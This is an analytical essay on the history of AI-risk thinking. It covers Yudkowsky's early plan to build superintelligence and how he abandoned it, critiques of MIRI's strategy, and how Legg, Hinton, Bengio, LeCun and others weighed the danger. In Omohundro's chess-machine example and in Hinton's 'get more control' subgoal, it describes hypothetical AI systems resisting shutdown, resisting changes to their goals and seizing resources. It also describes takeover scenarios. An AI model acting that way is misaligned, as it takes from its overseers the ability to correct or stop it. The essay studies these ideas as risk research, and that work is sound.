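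He also feared nanotechnology, by which he meant machines that build things atom by atom. In 1999 he guessed that it would arrive by 2010 at the latest, and he thought that somebody would almost certainly use it to destroy the world. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel quotes the passage (Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*). Yudkowsky concluded that superintelligence had to come first. In *Re: purpose of AIs*, a message from December 1999, he admitted that nobody could know what would follow, but thought it "probably better" than leaving human minds in charge until they blew themselves up.

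A year earlier, he had heard the main objection from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who later co-wrote the paper on the unilateralist's curse. Yudkowsky had argued that if morality is objective, a superintelligence will follow the same moral reasoning that people do. If it didn't, there would be a "REAL problem", but he saw no way of finding out "short of trying it". Bostrom replied that some very intelligent people are also very wicked. He thought a sufficiently intelligent being might recognise what is good without being moved to do it. He wanted the builders to give it "strong moral drives", including a high value on human survival, and to take as many precautions as they had time for.

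Yudkowsky (1998) replied on 6 December that this was "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that if builders made an AI place a large value on human survival but defined "human" too rigidly, it might keep people alive for trillions of years and forbid them even to cure their own boredom. He thought any error in the starting values would either cancel out or grow, so he preferred an AI that looked for correct answers to one that held a fixed set of them. He estimated a 1% chance that imposed values would bring paradise where the alternative was extermination. He also thought it would be immoral to make sure that the machine was kind to humans. He believed that delay always did harm, though circumstances might affect how much.

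Yudkowsky was right to worry about badly specified values, and that worry later became central to his case that AI is dangerous. But while it counts against Bostrom's remedy, it doesn't refute Bostrom's diagnosis. If nobody knows how to write good values into a machine, and a machine without them may not be good, the natural conclusion is to wait before building one.

The message also doesn't quite match Yudkowsky's later memory of himself. In 2008 he recalled having believed that any superintelligence would automatically do what was right. But in 1998 he wrote that he hoped and prayed it would, and that if it didn't, the result might be a hell beyond anyone's imagination. He compared the coming of superintelligence to a three-billion-ton truck that could run people over but that nobody could slow down. He could already picture the disaster, but he seems to have put it aside because he thought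 nobody could do anything about it.

### The argument that a meaningless life cancels out

In 1997, Yudkowsky also had what he considered close to a proof that building superintelligence was right. He reconstructed the argument in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), but warned that he didn't trust his reconstruction.

Yudkowsky's early argument for building superintelligence starts from not knowing whether life has any meaning. If it has none, every outcome is worth the same, so a person choosing what to do can ignore that possibility and act as if life has a meaning. Philosophers have failed for 2,500 years to find out what that meaning is, so the problem is probably too hard for humans. A superintelligence could solve it, so we should build one.

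This is an expected-utility calculation, in which each outcome's value is multiplied by its probability. Let *m* be the probability that life has a meaning. If it does, count a good future as 1 and the loss of everything as 0. Let *a* be the probability that a superintelligence would do what is right, and *h* the probability that humanity would reach a good future without one. The two choices are then worth:

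- Build: *m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × 0
- Don't build: *m* × *h* + (1 − *m*) × 0

The terms with (1 − *m*) are equal, so they cancel when we subtract, and the advantage of building is *m*(*a* − *h*). This step is sound and, as Yudkowsky later noticed, doesn't depend on the zero, because the terms would also cancel if every outcome in that world were worth 100.

But the cancellation doesn't show whether *a* − *h* is positive. Yudkowsky assumed that *a* was 1, which makes the advantage *m*(1 − *h*), and this can't be negative. If he had set *a* at 0.2 and *h* at 0.5, the advantage would have been −0.3*m*, and building would have been a mistake for any *m* above zero, though a smaller mistake for a smaller *m*.

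Yudkowsky had an answer for anyone who said that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. He argued that they were claiming either that wiping out humanity was right or that nothing was right, in which case they had no grounds for objecting. This leaves out the possibility, which Bostrom pointed out in 1998, that killing everyone is wrong and the machine does it anyway.

He also saw no use in delay because he had set *a* to 1. Safety work can only raise *a*, which he had already put at its maximum, so waiting meant risking nanotechnological war for no benefit. Without that assumption, his case would have depended on how bad things looked if superintelligence wasn't built. If *h* was only 0.1, building would still have been the better choice at *a* = 0.2. That argument for haste would have been coherent, but it would have rested on a wrong guess about when nanotechnology would arrive.

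He assumed that *a* was 1 because he thought of "should" as a force that moves any mind that understands it. *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008) says his mistake was to equate "universally compelling argument" with "right" without examining whether they were the same. A universally compelling argument might move every possible mind to do something that people would call monstrous, or no such argument might exist.

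Yudkowsky was good at finding holes in other people's reasoning, and he thinks he would have found this one in his own if he had wanted to. He asked whether he was allowed to believe positions he liked, but whether he was forced to believe ones he disliked. This was ordinary motivated reasoning, in someone who prided himself on rationality. He also saw no need to define "meaning" or "intelligence" carefully, because he had "proved" that he could ignore the case where life was meaningless.

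### Admitting the danger and carrying on

By his account, his first doubt came in 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. The calculation had assigned zero value to the case where life is meaningless. Replace that zero with *w*, how much better or worse off people would be by their own standards, and the advantage of building becomes *m*(*a* − *h*) + (1 − *m*)*w*. If the machine would kill them, *w* is negative, and the smaller *m* is, the more the second term matters.

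Yudkowsky had an easy way out, because if nothing is right, then respecting people's wishes isn't right either. He says he thought of this at once but kept thinking, partly because people who cared about their lives would have a reason to oppose his project. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the non-profit Yudkowsky had co-founded that year to build such a system. Atkins would presumably prefer not to die, whatever the meaning of life, and Yudkowsky didn't want him to fund something he would regret. The objection he imagined Atkins having influenced him more than the one Bostrom had actually made.

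The result was Friendly AI, his term for AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them, even once it is far more capable than they are. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, published in June, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that failure could be arbitrarily bad and that the future of humanity was at stake. The paper also proposes detailed safety measures. For example, an AI that had made 50,000 improvements to itself without anyone watching should stop trying to grow and call its programmers. If growth continued past 51,000 improvements, it should shut itself into stasis until they came.

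In the same text, he saw no good reason why a successful Friendly AI should not "race at maximum speed to superintelligence" and to as much material power as it could get. He argued that people fear power because humans evolved to abuse it, and he said his conclusion depended on this premise. He also opposed the obvious ways to restrain human developers. The table of contents marks both regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology) with a minus sign. In 2001, the institute forecast that its final AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

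By the middle of 2001, Yudkowsky had published his view that the system could endanger everybody, but he still meant to build it as soon as the institute could afford programmers. He says he gave up that plan in late 2002. His explanation of the eighteen months in between is the most useful part of the memoir.

Yudkowsky first considered safety as a contingency plan in case life was meaningless, which he thought unlikely. Having a fallback made it easier for him to doubt his old theory. He could admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, and later 20%. But each admission was small enough that he could patch his argument for the strategy and keep the strategy, so he never had to rethink it from the beginning. Changing one's mind gradually is usually sensible, but it was a bad habit in his case because if the plan had worked and he had been wrong, there would have been no chance to correct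 the mistake.

He also worried about his standing. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalls that people who worked on AGI respected anyone with running code and gave some credit to anyone who claimed to need only money, but had no respect for somebody who said "I'm not ready to write code". Yudkowsky dreaded their reaction, but he says that having absorbed their attitude himself held him back more.

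The last obstacle was that his own failure didn't feel real to him. He compares himself to a teenager who knows in principle that a car crash can kill but doesn't wear a seat belt. Researchers can easily imagine someone else solving the problem first, and founders know they can run out of money, but a mistake of their own that kills six billion people is much harder to picture. When researchers told him that careless rivals would win if he stopped to work on safety, he suspected that they feared the rivals far more than making such a mistake. He concedes that it is unsafe to say what other people are thinking, but he had used the same argument himself.

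Yudkowsky concluded that he "was not being graded on a curve". A project can be the best one available and still be unsafe. This doesn't refute the race argument, but it suggests how the argument can mislead builders. They may never ask whether their project is good enough because they are too busy comparing it with others.

A technical insight finally changed his mind. He was trying to write a science fiction story about a physical effect that forced a particular outcome without any thinking. He compared it with human intelligence and natural selection, and saw that all three restrict the future to a narrow range of possibilities. Such a process can steer towards any outcome without wanting it or considering it right. When he reconsidered his old design, he thought that, so far as it was coherent, it would have exterminated humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose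 tools, such as computers with no programs to run. He asked himself how he had missed something so obvious for six years.

### How much one memoir can bear

Yudkowsky had no working system, and nothing he built came close to being dangerous. He thinks that saying he nearly destroyed the world would flatter him, but that saying he had no code to run would let him off too lightly, because he fully intended to write it. The missing system still matters a lot for assessing builders, because without one, no experiment could have shown him that he was wrong. Developers today can watch their models misbehave, which gives them a chance to correct their theories, but they also have revenue from those models to lose.

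Money explains little of Yudkowsky's case. Donations funded his work, and he guessed that a corporate researcher he met in the same field earned at least three times as much as he did. He was an idealist on a modest salary, yet he published a warning about the end of humanity and went on with the project for another year and a half. Removing the financial conflict of interest from AI companies would therefore not be enough to make their judgement reliable. One case can show this, but not whether the people now at Anthropic or Google DeepMind are making the same mistake.

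His explanation of the delay is also weaker evidence than the delay itself. The messages and the 2001 text confirm what he believed and roughly when, but only his memory supports the claims about status, seat belts and rivals. By 2008 he also had a reason to tell the story this way, because he was trying to persuade other researchers to stop and think, and he says he has them in mind. More recently, he has written that he dislikes people who fail at something and then argue that nobody else could have done better, which is a reason to be careful about generalizing from his youth to other builders.

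### No test of competence

Nobody checked whether Yudkowsky was fit to build a superintelligence before he tried, and in *Above-Average AI Scientists* (2008) he argues that the same was true of everyone else. At an early conference on AGI, he had lunch with a man who led a funded AGI project at a major corporation. The man had staff, plenty of computing power and better academic credentials than Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky mentioned evolutionary psychology and learned that the man was a creationist. He then understood "on a gut level" that nobody had to pass a test to start such a project.

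He also suggests that AGI came to attract people who hadn't grasped how hard it was. In the early days of AI, brilliant people such as John McCarthy tried to build general intelligence because nobody knew the difficulty. By 2008 the best researchers knew what they could and couldn't do, and worked on narrower problems. If he was right, this selection effect filled the field with the people least likely to see the danger.

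The evidence is thin. It consists of one lunch, his impressions of people at a few conferences, and his sense of how formidable various researchers seemed from their websites. Readers objected at the time that a person's religion needn't affect his engineering. Others answered that someone who is wrong about how natural minds arose will probably be wrong about how to make artificial ones. Yudkowsky admits that he was a poor judge of the field when he was young, because he compared himself with other people who announced AGI projects and became much too impressed with himself.

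His description of the researchers is also out of date. Frontier developers now hire many of the best people in AI, and nobody can become a frontier developer without raising enormous sums. His narrower claim about tests is still more accurate. Investors and hiring committees judge whether people can build a powerful system, but they don't usually examine whether those people can tell when a system is too dangerous to build.

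### How far to defer to someone who was wrong before

Yudkowsky now thinks that AI built on the present course is almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-middling single-digit percentage. He thinks Yudkowsky's view deserves no more deference than that of anyone else who is clever and has thought about the subject for a long time.

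Garfinkel points to Yudkowsky's forecasts of nanotechnology by 2010 and superhuman AI around 2008 or 2010. He also cites a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, in which Yudkowsky expected a small team with a few deep insights and little computing power to produce an AI that rewrote itself and transformed the world very suddenly. Progress since then has needed vast amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel calls his own examples cherry-picked, and thought there was about a 50% chance that he would want to correct something in the essay.

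Yudkowsky has written at length about why he took so long to see the danger, and has disowned his work from before 2003. But Garfinkel could find no similar self-criticism about Yudkowsky's habit of making dramatic, confident forecasts about technology. On this reading, Yudkowsky went from thinking superintelligence would be good to thinking it would be fatal, but was nearly certain both times.

One defender replied that the institute had presented its forecast only as a guess, and that the forecast depended heavily on funding. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, thought Garfinkel's claim about deference was plainly false. He argued that people who open up a new subject will get things wrong, that a mixed record is "the price of entry", and that most people with cleaner records never made a big claim. Ngo agrees that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but would correct for this and still take his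 general picture of the problem very seriously.

Rohin Shah objected that the exact numbers matter when people have to act. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, then preventing a man-made plague that would also kill everyone is useful in only one future out of 10,000. If the figure is below 50%, the same work is useful in more than half of futures.

In later reflections, Garfinkel qualifies his argument. He calls his central claim about deference "importantly under-supported", because he never really weighed the bad forecasts against Yudkowsky's early insights. He also says that reading old mailing lists had given him the impression that a dramatic, overconfident belief guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, and that he picked the examples that came to mind first. He then realised that the sample was quite possibly biased.

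He stands by the charge of overconfidence, however, and rejects the reply that a forecast from 1999 is no more telling than a silly school essay. He seems right, since few people of twenty decide that a technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade, found an organisation and spend years on it. Ngo's defence strongly supports Yudkowsky's judgement about which dangers deserve investigation, where he was early and many experts have since followed him. It gives much less support to his probabilities, because a person can be unusually good at noticing a problem that others have missed and still be badly calibrated about how it will turn out.

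### The second plan and the third

After 2002 Yudkowsky no longer wanted to start coding immediately, but he hadn't given up on building superintelligence. In a message dated 9 December 2002, which a reader quoted in a comment on the 2008 essay, he offered his ideas on enhancing human intelligence to anyone willing to spend at least $100 million a year. Nobody was, so he continued with AI. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, his 2004 proposal for what a Friendly AI should want, warns that the designer's good intentions won't affect the outcome until somebody solves the technical problem. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in a comment on the 2008 essay that anyone who solved safety first was unlikely to build AGI first.

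By 2013 the institute had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). That October, Yudkowsky explained its mission to a group that included Dario Amodei. He said civilisation wasn't handling the problem, so the mission was to "just go do it". The work didn't have to happen "in MIRI's basement", he said, but it needed a project with far more concern for safety than any he could see. His standard was much higher than in 1998. He told them that anyone who could really guarantee a 90% chance of success could probably raise it to 99.99999%, and ought to. He doubted that statistical testing could reach even 90%, because a system that became superintelligent would face conditions unlike any in the tests. Amodei was sceptical that an AI with learned components nobody fully understood would necessarily be dangerous. The exchange is in *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, a transcript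 published by Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had argued with Yudkowsky about this since 2004, thinks the second plan repeated the mistake of the first. Dai (2025) argues in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that it was a bad plan even if the engineering had been easy. A small team would have had to settle disputed questions about the nature of morality, build its answers into a machine, and find every hidden flaw by itself. Cryptographers have published proofs that a system was secure, invited the whole research community to attack it, and learned years later that one of their assumptions was false. A small group working quickly and partly in secret could not have justified nearly as much confidence. The plan was therefore either pointless, because a team careful enough to know this would never have switched the machine on, or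 reckless, because the team would have switched it on anyway.

Dai has two further objections that don't depend on the team's competence. He argues that success would have given a few people power over the whole world, and that most people, if asked, would not have trusted them with it. He also blames the plan for inspiring DeepMind and OpenAI to join the race.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes took the other side, partly as devil's advocate. As he understood it, MIRI's pitch had always been that its plan was very bad and every other plan was worse, so listing the plan's faults doesn't refute it. He argued that somebody will eventually build superintelligence, and that a large international project would probably have most of the same faults. He also doubted that DeepMind's founders were trying to beat MIRI, since they had probably expected it to fail. If Yudkowsky sped up the race,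 Byrnes argued, he did so by telling people how important superintelligence would be, which he could have done without planning to build it.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the argument took place, disputed that MIRI had ever planned to take over the world by itself. He remembered it as mainly wanting to make technical progress, build up a research field and help decision-makers think clearly. Dai softened his wording in response. The 2013 transcript supports something between the two accounts. Yudkowsky expected a project that shared his concerns to build the machine, but did not insist that it be his own.

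Around the mid-2010s, MIRI's researchers changed plans again, from an AI that would look after the world indefinitely to a more limited one that would do a single large task to end the immediate danger. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, recalls discussions of melting all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. Several years of mostly confidential research followed. As Habryka understands it, the researchers eventually saw that this wouldn't work either and stopped.

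Habryka wrote in 2025 that MIRI now works for an international ban on building superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a ban in their book. As Byrnes understands him, Yudkowsky believes a halt could last perhaps a decade or two, after which humanity would still need another plan. A halt wouldn't require anyone to trust MIRI with a superintelligence, so the proposal avoids Dai's main objection. But Dai says MIRI abandoned its earlier plan mainly because the technical problem proved too hard. If the research had gone better, MIRI's members would have had to decide for themselves whether their machine was safe to switch on.

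## Other AI researchers who saw the danger, and what each did next

Yudkowsky changed course before he had built anything. Researchers with stronger credentials, some of whom had working systems, also encountered the argument that AI might escape human control, and they responded in very different ways. We can compare them by what each was building, when they first spoke of the danger, what changed their mind, what they would have lost by changing course, and what they did.

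As early as 1951, Alan Turing thought that once machines could think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control. In 1965 I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, described how this might happen. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Both passages appear in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 list of prominent researchers who took the risk seriously.

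### Building general intelligence before it was respectable

Steve Omohundro was a computer science professor at the University of Illinois, where he worked on machine vision and machine learning. He later studied systems that improve their own software. In his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, he asked what such a system would do, largely regardless of the goal its designers gave it.

A machine whose only goal is to win chess games, and which can predict the results of its actions, has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it would then win no more games. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, including other people's, because that would help it play better. If its owners tried to change its goal to winning at draughts, it would have a reason to resist, because it would win less chess. These reasons come from having a goal and being able to plan, and don't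 require fear or ambition.

The argument applies only to systems that look far ahead and pursue a goal consistently, not to a program that picks the best move on the board and never considers its own off switch. So Omohundro was describing machines that nobody had built yet, and he didn't conclude that people should stop trying to build them. He wanted a new science of "utility engineering" to work out which goals would lead a machine to produce results people wanted. By 2015, according to Slate Star Codex, he was running a think tank devoted to making intelligent technology beneficial. He had made the danger his research subject, which is probably the least painful way for a researcher to change course.

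Shane Legg saw the danger at about the same time and decided to build. In his doctoral thesis he wrote that if anything ever approached absolute power, a superintelligent machine would come close. He also argued with Yudkowsky in the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* in 2008. If somebody was going to switch on a superintelligent machine, he wrote, he would rather it was one "that will only probably kill us" than one that almost certainly would because its makers had never considered safety. (The comment is almost certainly Legg's, because it answers a reply that Yudkowsky had addressed to him by name.)

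He had already objected that a group which put safety first, as Yudkowsky's did, would probably not be the first to build AGI, and most of the AI researchers he talked to thought worrying about AGI safety was nuts. He therefore wanted to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, since that was likely to be the one that mattered.

This is the race argument in an extreme form. If a carelessly built machine is certain to arrive and has a 99% chance of killing everyone, a machine with a 60% chance is a great improvement. But someone who reasons this way may accept almost any risk if he thinks his rivals are reckless enough. Another commenter replied that a plan with a small chance of success makes sense only when disaster is otherwise nearly certain, and asked how Legg could know that his plan had any chance.

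In 2009 Legg suggested an organisation that would fund several promising AGI teams and drop those that made no progress. In 2010 he co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* points out that the interview in which he put the chance of extinction at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" came a year after that, so he was already building AI when he gave those figures. The interview was part of a series that the blogger Alexander Kruel started in 2011, according to LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI*.

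Legg told Kruel that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", ahead of an engineered pathogen. He didn't think anyone could solve safety first, because nobody knew how a human-level AI would work. Until somebody did, he expected any abstract analysis to be shaky. He also worried that if mainstream researchers became alarmed late, large companies or governments might panic in secret and start an arms race.

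Legg has led DeepMind's technical team for AGI safety from the beginning, according to TIME. By 2017 the safety work included a "big red button" to stop a misbehaving system, though he also spent much of his time on hiring and on choosing the company's research directions. When Google bought DeepMind, the founders obtained promises that nobody would use the company's work for espionage or defence, and that an ethics board would oversee the research as it came closer to AGI.

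Legg's bet succeeds only if his influence inside DeepMind lowered the risk by more than DeepMind's success raised it. The company's rise helped motivate OpenAI's founders to start a rival. That competition is close to the arms race he feared, though idealists started it rather than panicking governments. Nobody can know what would have happened without DeepMind, and Legg had no obvious way to measure his effect on the risk, so he could not have found out if his bet was failing.

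Hugo de Garis was willing to accept a greater danger than Legg was. He spent the 1990s and 2000s trying to build artificial brains in Japan, Belgium, the United States and China. In his 2005 book *The Artilect War*, he predicted that humanity would divide over whether to build machines of godlike intelligence, and that the war between the two sides would kill billions of people. He also thought the machines might exterminate the survivors. He described himself as torn but favoured building the machines, because he thought creating such beings was a grand enough purpose to justify the risk.

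De Garis wasn't alone. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected robots to surpass people by 2050 and welcomed them as humanity's heirs. De Garis expected a catastrophe and said so publicly, so better tests or more candour would have changed nothing. He disagreed with most people about what is acceptable, and few of them would have chosen him to decide it.

Ben Goertzel, who had once employed Legg and helped him popularise the term AGI, studied the argument for danger and rejected it. Someone signing as "Ben G", apparently Goertzel, also commented on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay. He doubted that theory alone would produce big breakthroughs in AGI. He wrote that if one came from a practical project such as his own, it would be very good that people like Yudkowsky had thought deeply about safety, because they could help guide the next steps. This assumes there would be enough time after the breakthrough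 to use their help.

Goertzel gave his full answer in 2010, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The idea was that anyone who built an advanced AGI without first proving it friendly would probably end the human race. Goertzel replied that nobody had set out a rigorous argument for this. He thought a machine that people had designed and taught would be nothing like a mind picked at random from all possible minds. He also expected early systems to develop slowly enough for researchers to study them and learn what made them safe.

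In the forum discussion that followed, one participant argued that intelligence beyond a certain point requires empathy, because a mind without it would suffer too many bad consequences. Another asked him how much empathy he had for an *E. coli* bacterium.

Yudkowsky and Goertzel disagreed mainly about the burden of proof. Yudkowsky wanted proof that the machine was safe before anyone built it, while Goertzel wanted a rigorous argument that it was dangerous before anyone stopped. Neither could meet the other's demand, so the outcome depended on who set the default. Goertzel had staked his career on building AGI, which gave him an obvious motive to choose the default he did, but the motive doesn't make his reasoning bad. David McAllester, a computer scientist in Chicago, thought that self-improving machines would be "incredibly dangerous", but he also believed that the first AGIs would be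 safe and would provide an excellent test bed.

### The pioneers of deep learning

These four worked at the edge of their field, mostly on machines that didn't exist. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, by contrast, developed deep learning, the method today's AI depends on. Deep learning uses neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units, roughly as brains do. The units are arranged in many layers. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for this work.

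For most of Hinton's career, neural networks did little worth fearing. When he saw *The Terminator* in the 1980s, he was pleased that the film's murderous AI was a neural network, because it made the technology look promising. He thought his project might succeed in a century, after his death. Rothman (2023) tells these stories in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, a profile for *The New Yorker*.

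By 2015, deep learning was breaking records in speech and image recognition, and Hinton was working for Google. Another *New Yorker* writer met him that year at a conference in London. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) describes him chatting with Nick Bostrom. Hinton expected AI to arrive "no sooner than 2070". He said he was "in the camp that is hopeless", because he thought political systems would use the technology to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then. Hinton replied that he could give "the usual arguments", but that his real reason was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

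This reminded Khatchadourian of Robert Oppenheimer, who had said of the atomic bomb, "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". Oppenheimer added that people argue about what to do with such a thing only after the technical success. That works only if there is time between success and use when people can still decide. There was a short interval with the bomb, but there might be none with a superintelligence that its makers couldn't control, as Yudkowsky, Legg and Hinton all had reason to know.

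Hinton's answer also casts some doubt on the usual arguments. He evidently knew them and could have defended his work by citing medical benefits or inevitable rivals, but he said they weren't the real reason. He made the remark in passing, with an awkward smile, as a conference wound down. If it was true, though, an outsider who refuted the usual arguments would not have changed what he did.

Khatchadourian then asked whether people could control an AI. Hinton said there was "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. He gave the exception of a baby, which can control its mother because she is biologically wired to respond to it. He seemed about to say more, but someone interrupted.

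Hinton left Google in 2023, at seventy-five, and began to warn that AI might threaten humanity's existence. One of the two things that had changed his mind was how good the systems had become. He had turned down an interview by emailing a single line, "Fox News is an oxy moron", and asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. It missed the pun at first. He was astonished when, after he pointed out the space in "oxy moron", it explained that he was comparing the channel to OxyContin, an addictive painkiller.

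The second was an idea from his own research. In his last years at Google he tried to design chips that learned as brains do, with the knowledge built into each piece of hardware. Such a chip would use very little power, but nobody could copy what it had learned, so that knowledge would be lost when the chip died. The comparison convinced him that digital systems had an enormous advantage, because ten thousand copies of a network can each learn something different and then share it all.

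Bengio, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, notes that human speech carries about 39 bits of information a second. If a network stored 100 billion connection strengths at 16 bits each, reciting them at that rate would take about 1,300 years, while a ten-gigabit link would carry them in under three minutes.

Here, inside knowledge helped a builder see a danger. But fast copying shows only that machines could become more capable than people, not that they would turn on people. To argue that they might, Hinton relied on reasoning much like Omohundro's. He told Rothman that a useful system must be able to set its own subgoals, and that one subgoal that helps with almost everything is to "get more control".

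He still didn't think anyone could stop the technology. He declined to sign a letter calling for a six-month pause in research because China wouldn't pause, and he said people might be better off without AI but weren't going to give it up. He doesn't regret his work. He says nobody thought it would succeed when he started, and later nobody thought it would succeed so quickly. That is a fair defence of his first few decades, but a weaker one of the years after 2015, when he already expected governments to abuse the technology and said he continued because of the sweetness of discovery.

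Bengio had longer to think about the danger before he acted, and he has described his delay in more detail. He began his research in 1986 and for most of his career thought of it as a pure pursuit of knowledge. When deep learning became an industry, he began to address its social effects, such as discrimination and autonomous weapons, and helped write ethical guidelines. He also read a draft of *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book in which the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of superhuman AI.

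Bengio understood Russell's argument but hadn't "fully digested" what it meant for his own career. He went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". He told himself, as many others did, that human-level AI was decades or centuries away, that the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to seem threatening, and that society would enjoy great benefits long before there was any danger. He also thought it was hard to design safety measures for a machine so far off, since it would probably work quite differently from anything he knew. It never crossed his mind that some knowledge might be too dangerous to share.

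When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, its abilities impressed him more than its failures reassured him. He had argued in his papers that deep learning still lacked deliberate reasoning, but GPT-4 reasoned noticeably better than its predecessor, probably without any fundamental change in design. He had also spent more than two years working on his own method for closing that gap. For these reasons, he cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

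Bengio then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable, although researchers, "myself included until now", were racing to build one. He says this is hard to accept largely because of self-image. People want to believe their work does good, and it is painful to think it may have contributed to something very destructive, so they brush the thought aside or look for a comforting argument. He writes that he often thought of his grandchild, then 20 months old, and that on some days he wished he could push the whole subject away.

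Bengio, like Yudkowsky, describes accepting a danger in principle for years before it became real to him. Both men were writing from memory and trying to persuade colleagues. But Bengio's explanation is easy to believe, because it makes him look worse than a simple story of new evidence would have. He had encountered the argument in Russell's book about four years earlier, and the main effect of ChatGPT was to remove his excuse for setting it aside.

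Unlike Hinton, Bengio signed the letter asking for caution. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to develop AI that is safe by design. LawZero is under no pressure to rush a product to market, but its researchers are also building AI, and someone will have to judge whether they have made it safe.

LeCun was Hinton's student and collaborator, and in 2023 he was running AI research at Meta. "I'm not scared of A.I.," he told Rothman. He thought it would be relatively easy to give AI systems objectives that matched people's own. He also said that the desire to dominate comes from testosterone and has nothing to do with intelligence.

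LeCun may be right about testosterone, but Omohundro's chess machine resists being switched off without any drive to dominate, because being off would stop it from winning at chess. LeCun's case therefore depends on his other claim, that designers will find it easy to specify the right objectives. A machine that takes control of things in pursuit of the right objectives may be harmless or even useful, but a lack of aggression won't make it safe if its objectives are wrong.

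LeCun also thought that human-level AI was further off. A teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours, and a cat can plan a series of jumps to the top of a shelf, but no AI system of 2023 learned about the physical world nearly as well. He called closing this gap the big challenge of the next decade. This is in some tension with his view that future AI will be easy to control, because the more it differs from present systems, the less anyone can know about how easy controlling it will be.

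### The seven compared

The costs in this table are partly inferred from each person's position, since only Bengio has written about his at length.

| Person | What they were building | First spoke of the danger | What changed their mind | Cost of changing course | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Omohundro | Machine learning systems, then self-improving software | By 2008 | Apparently, working out how a self-improving system would behave | Probably small | Made the danger his research subject |
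| Shane Legg | Theory of machine intelligence, then DeepMind's systems | By 2008 | Nothing visible; he saw it early | Small before 2010, very large afterwards | Co-founded DeepMind and led its safety work |
| Hugo de Garis | Artificial brains | By 2005 | Nothing; he thought the result worth the risk | His life's project | Went on building |
| Ben Goertzel | AGI software | Rejected the strong form of the argument in 2010 | Nothing | His life's project | Went on building |
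| Geoffrey Hinton | Neural networks | By 2015 | Fast progress, and the advantages of digital systems | Small at seventy-five | Left Google and gave warnings |
| Yoshua Bengio | Neural networks that reason | 2023 | ChatGPT, GPT-4 and his own research | His belief that his work did good | Moved to safety and founded LawZero |
| Yann LeCun | Neural networks at Meta | Denied it in 2023 | Nothing | His post, and a well-known public position | Went on building |

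### A date, a danger and a job

"He changed his mind about AI" can mean that a researcher expects advanced AI sooner, thinks it more dangerous, or has started doing something else. Newspapers tend to report these as a single change, but one often happens without the others.

Hinton mainly changed his mind about when the danger would arrive. In 2015, when he thought it lay beyond 2070, he already doubted that people could control a system more intelligent than themselves, and he expected governments to misuse such a system. His work on digital systems gave him another reason to worry. Bengio also came to think the danger was closer, and he stopped believing that the field was on a good course overall.

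Expecting human-level AI sooner can greatly increase a researcher's estimate of the risk, even if his other views stay the same. Suppose he thinks that human-level AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that it has a 5% chance of arriving in the next 20 years. The risk over that period is 0.5%. If he now puts the chance of arrival at 95%, the risk becomes 9.5%, nineteen times higher. His colleagues may think he has suddenly become a pessimist, though he considers the technology exactly as dangerous as before.

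In 2011 Legg gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028, and years later he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that he still expected it around then. In *System Two Safety*, a talk to safety researchers, Legg (2023) said he had been thinking about AI safety for about 20 years. He proposed that the best way to build a safe AGI might be to do the obvious thing, and asked his listeners to tell him afterwards why this was a terrible idea. He had a much better record on timing than Hinton or Bengio and took the danger seriously long before either of them, but unlike them he helped to found a frontier developer.

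A builder's estimate of the danger doesn't reliably predict what the builder will do. Omohundro and Legg agreed in 2008 that superintelligent machines could be extremely dangerous, yet Omohundro studied the danger from outside and Legg set out to reach AGI first. The same systems alarmed Hinton and Bengio in the same months, but they disagreed about whether to ask for a pause. These researchers differed mostly in their opinions of other people, such as whether rivals would be careless or whether China would stop.

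Researchers' reasons for not acting also changed as AGI seemed to get closer. Bengio thought it was too early to design safety measures for an unknown machine while AGI seemed far away. Hinton thought competition made it too late to stop once AGI seemed close. Each argument was reasonable at the time, but researchers who move straight from the first to the second will never think it is time to hold back. Someone could ask a builder who makes either argument when the right time would be.

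### The people nobody remembers

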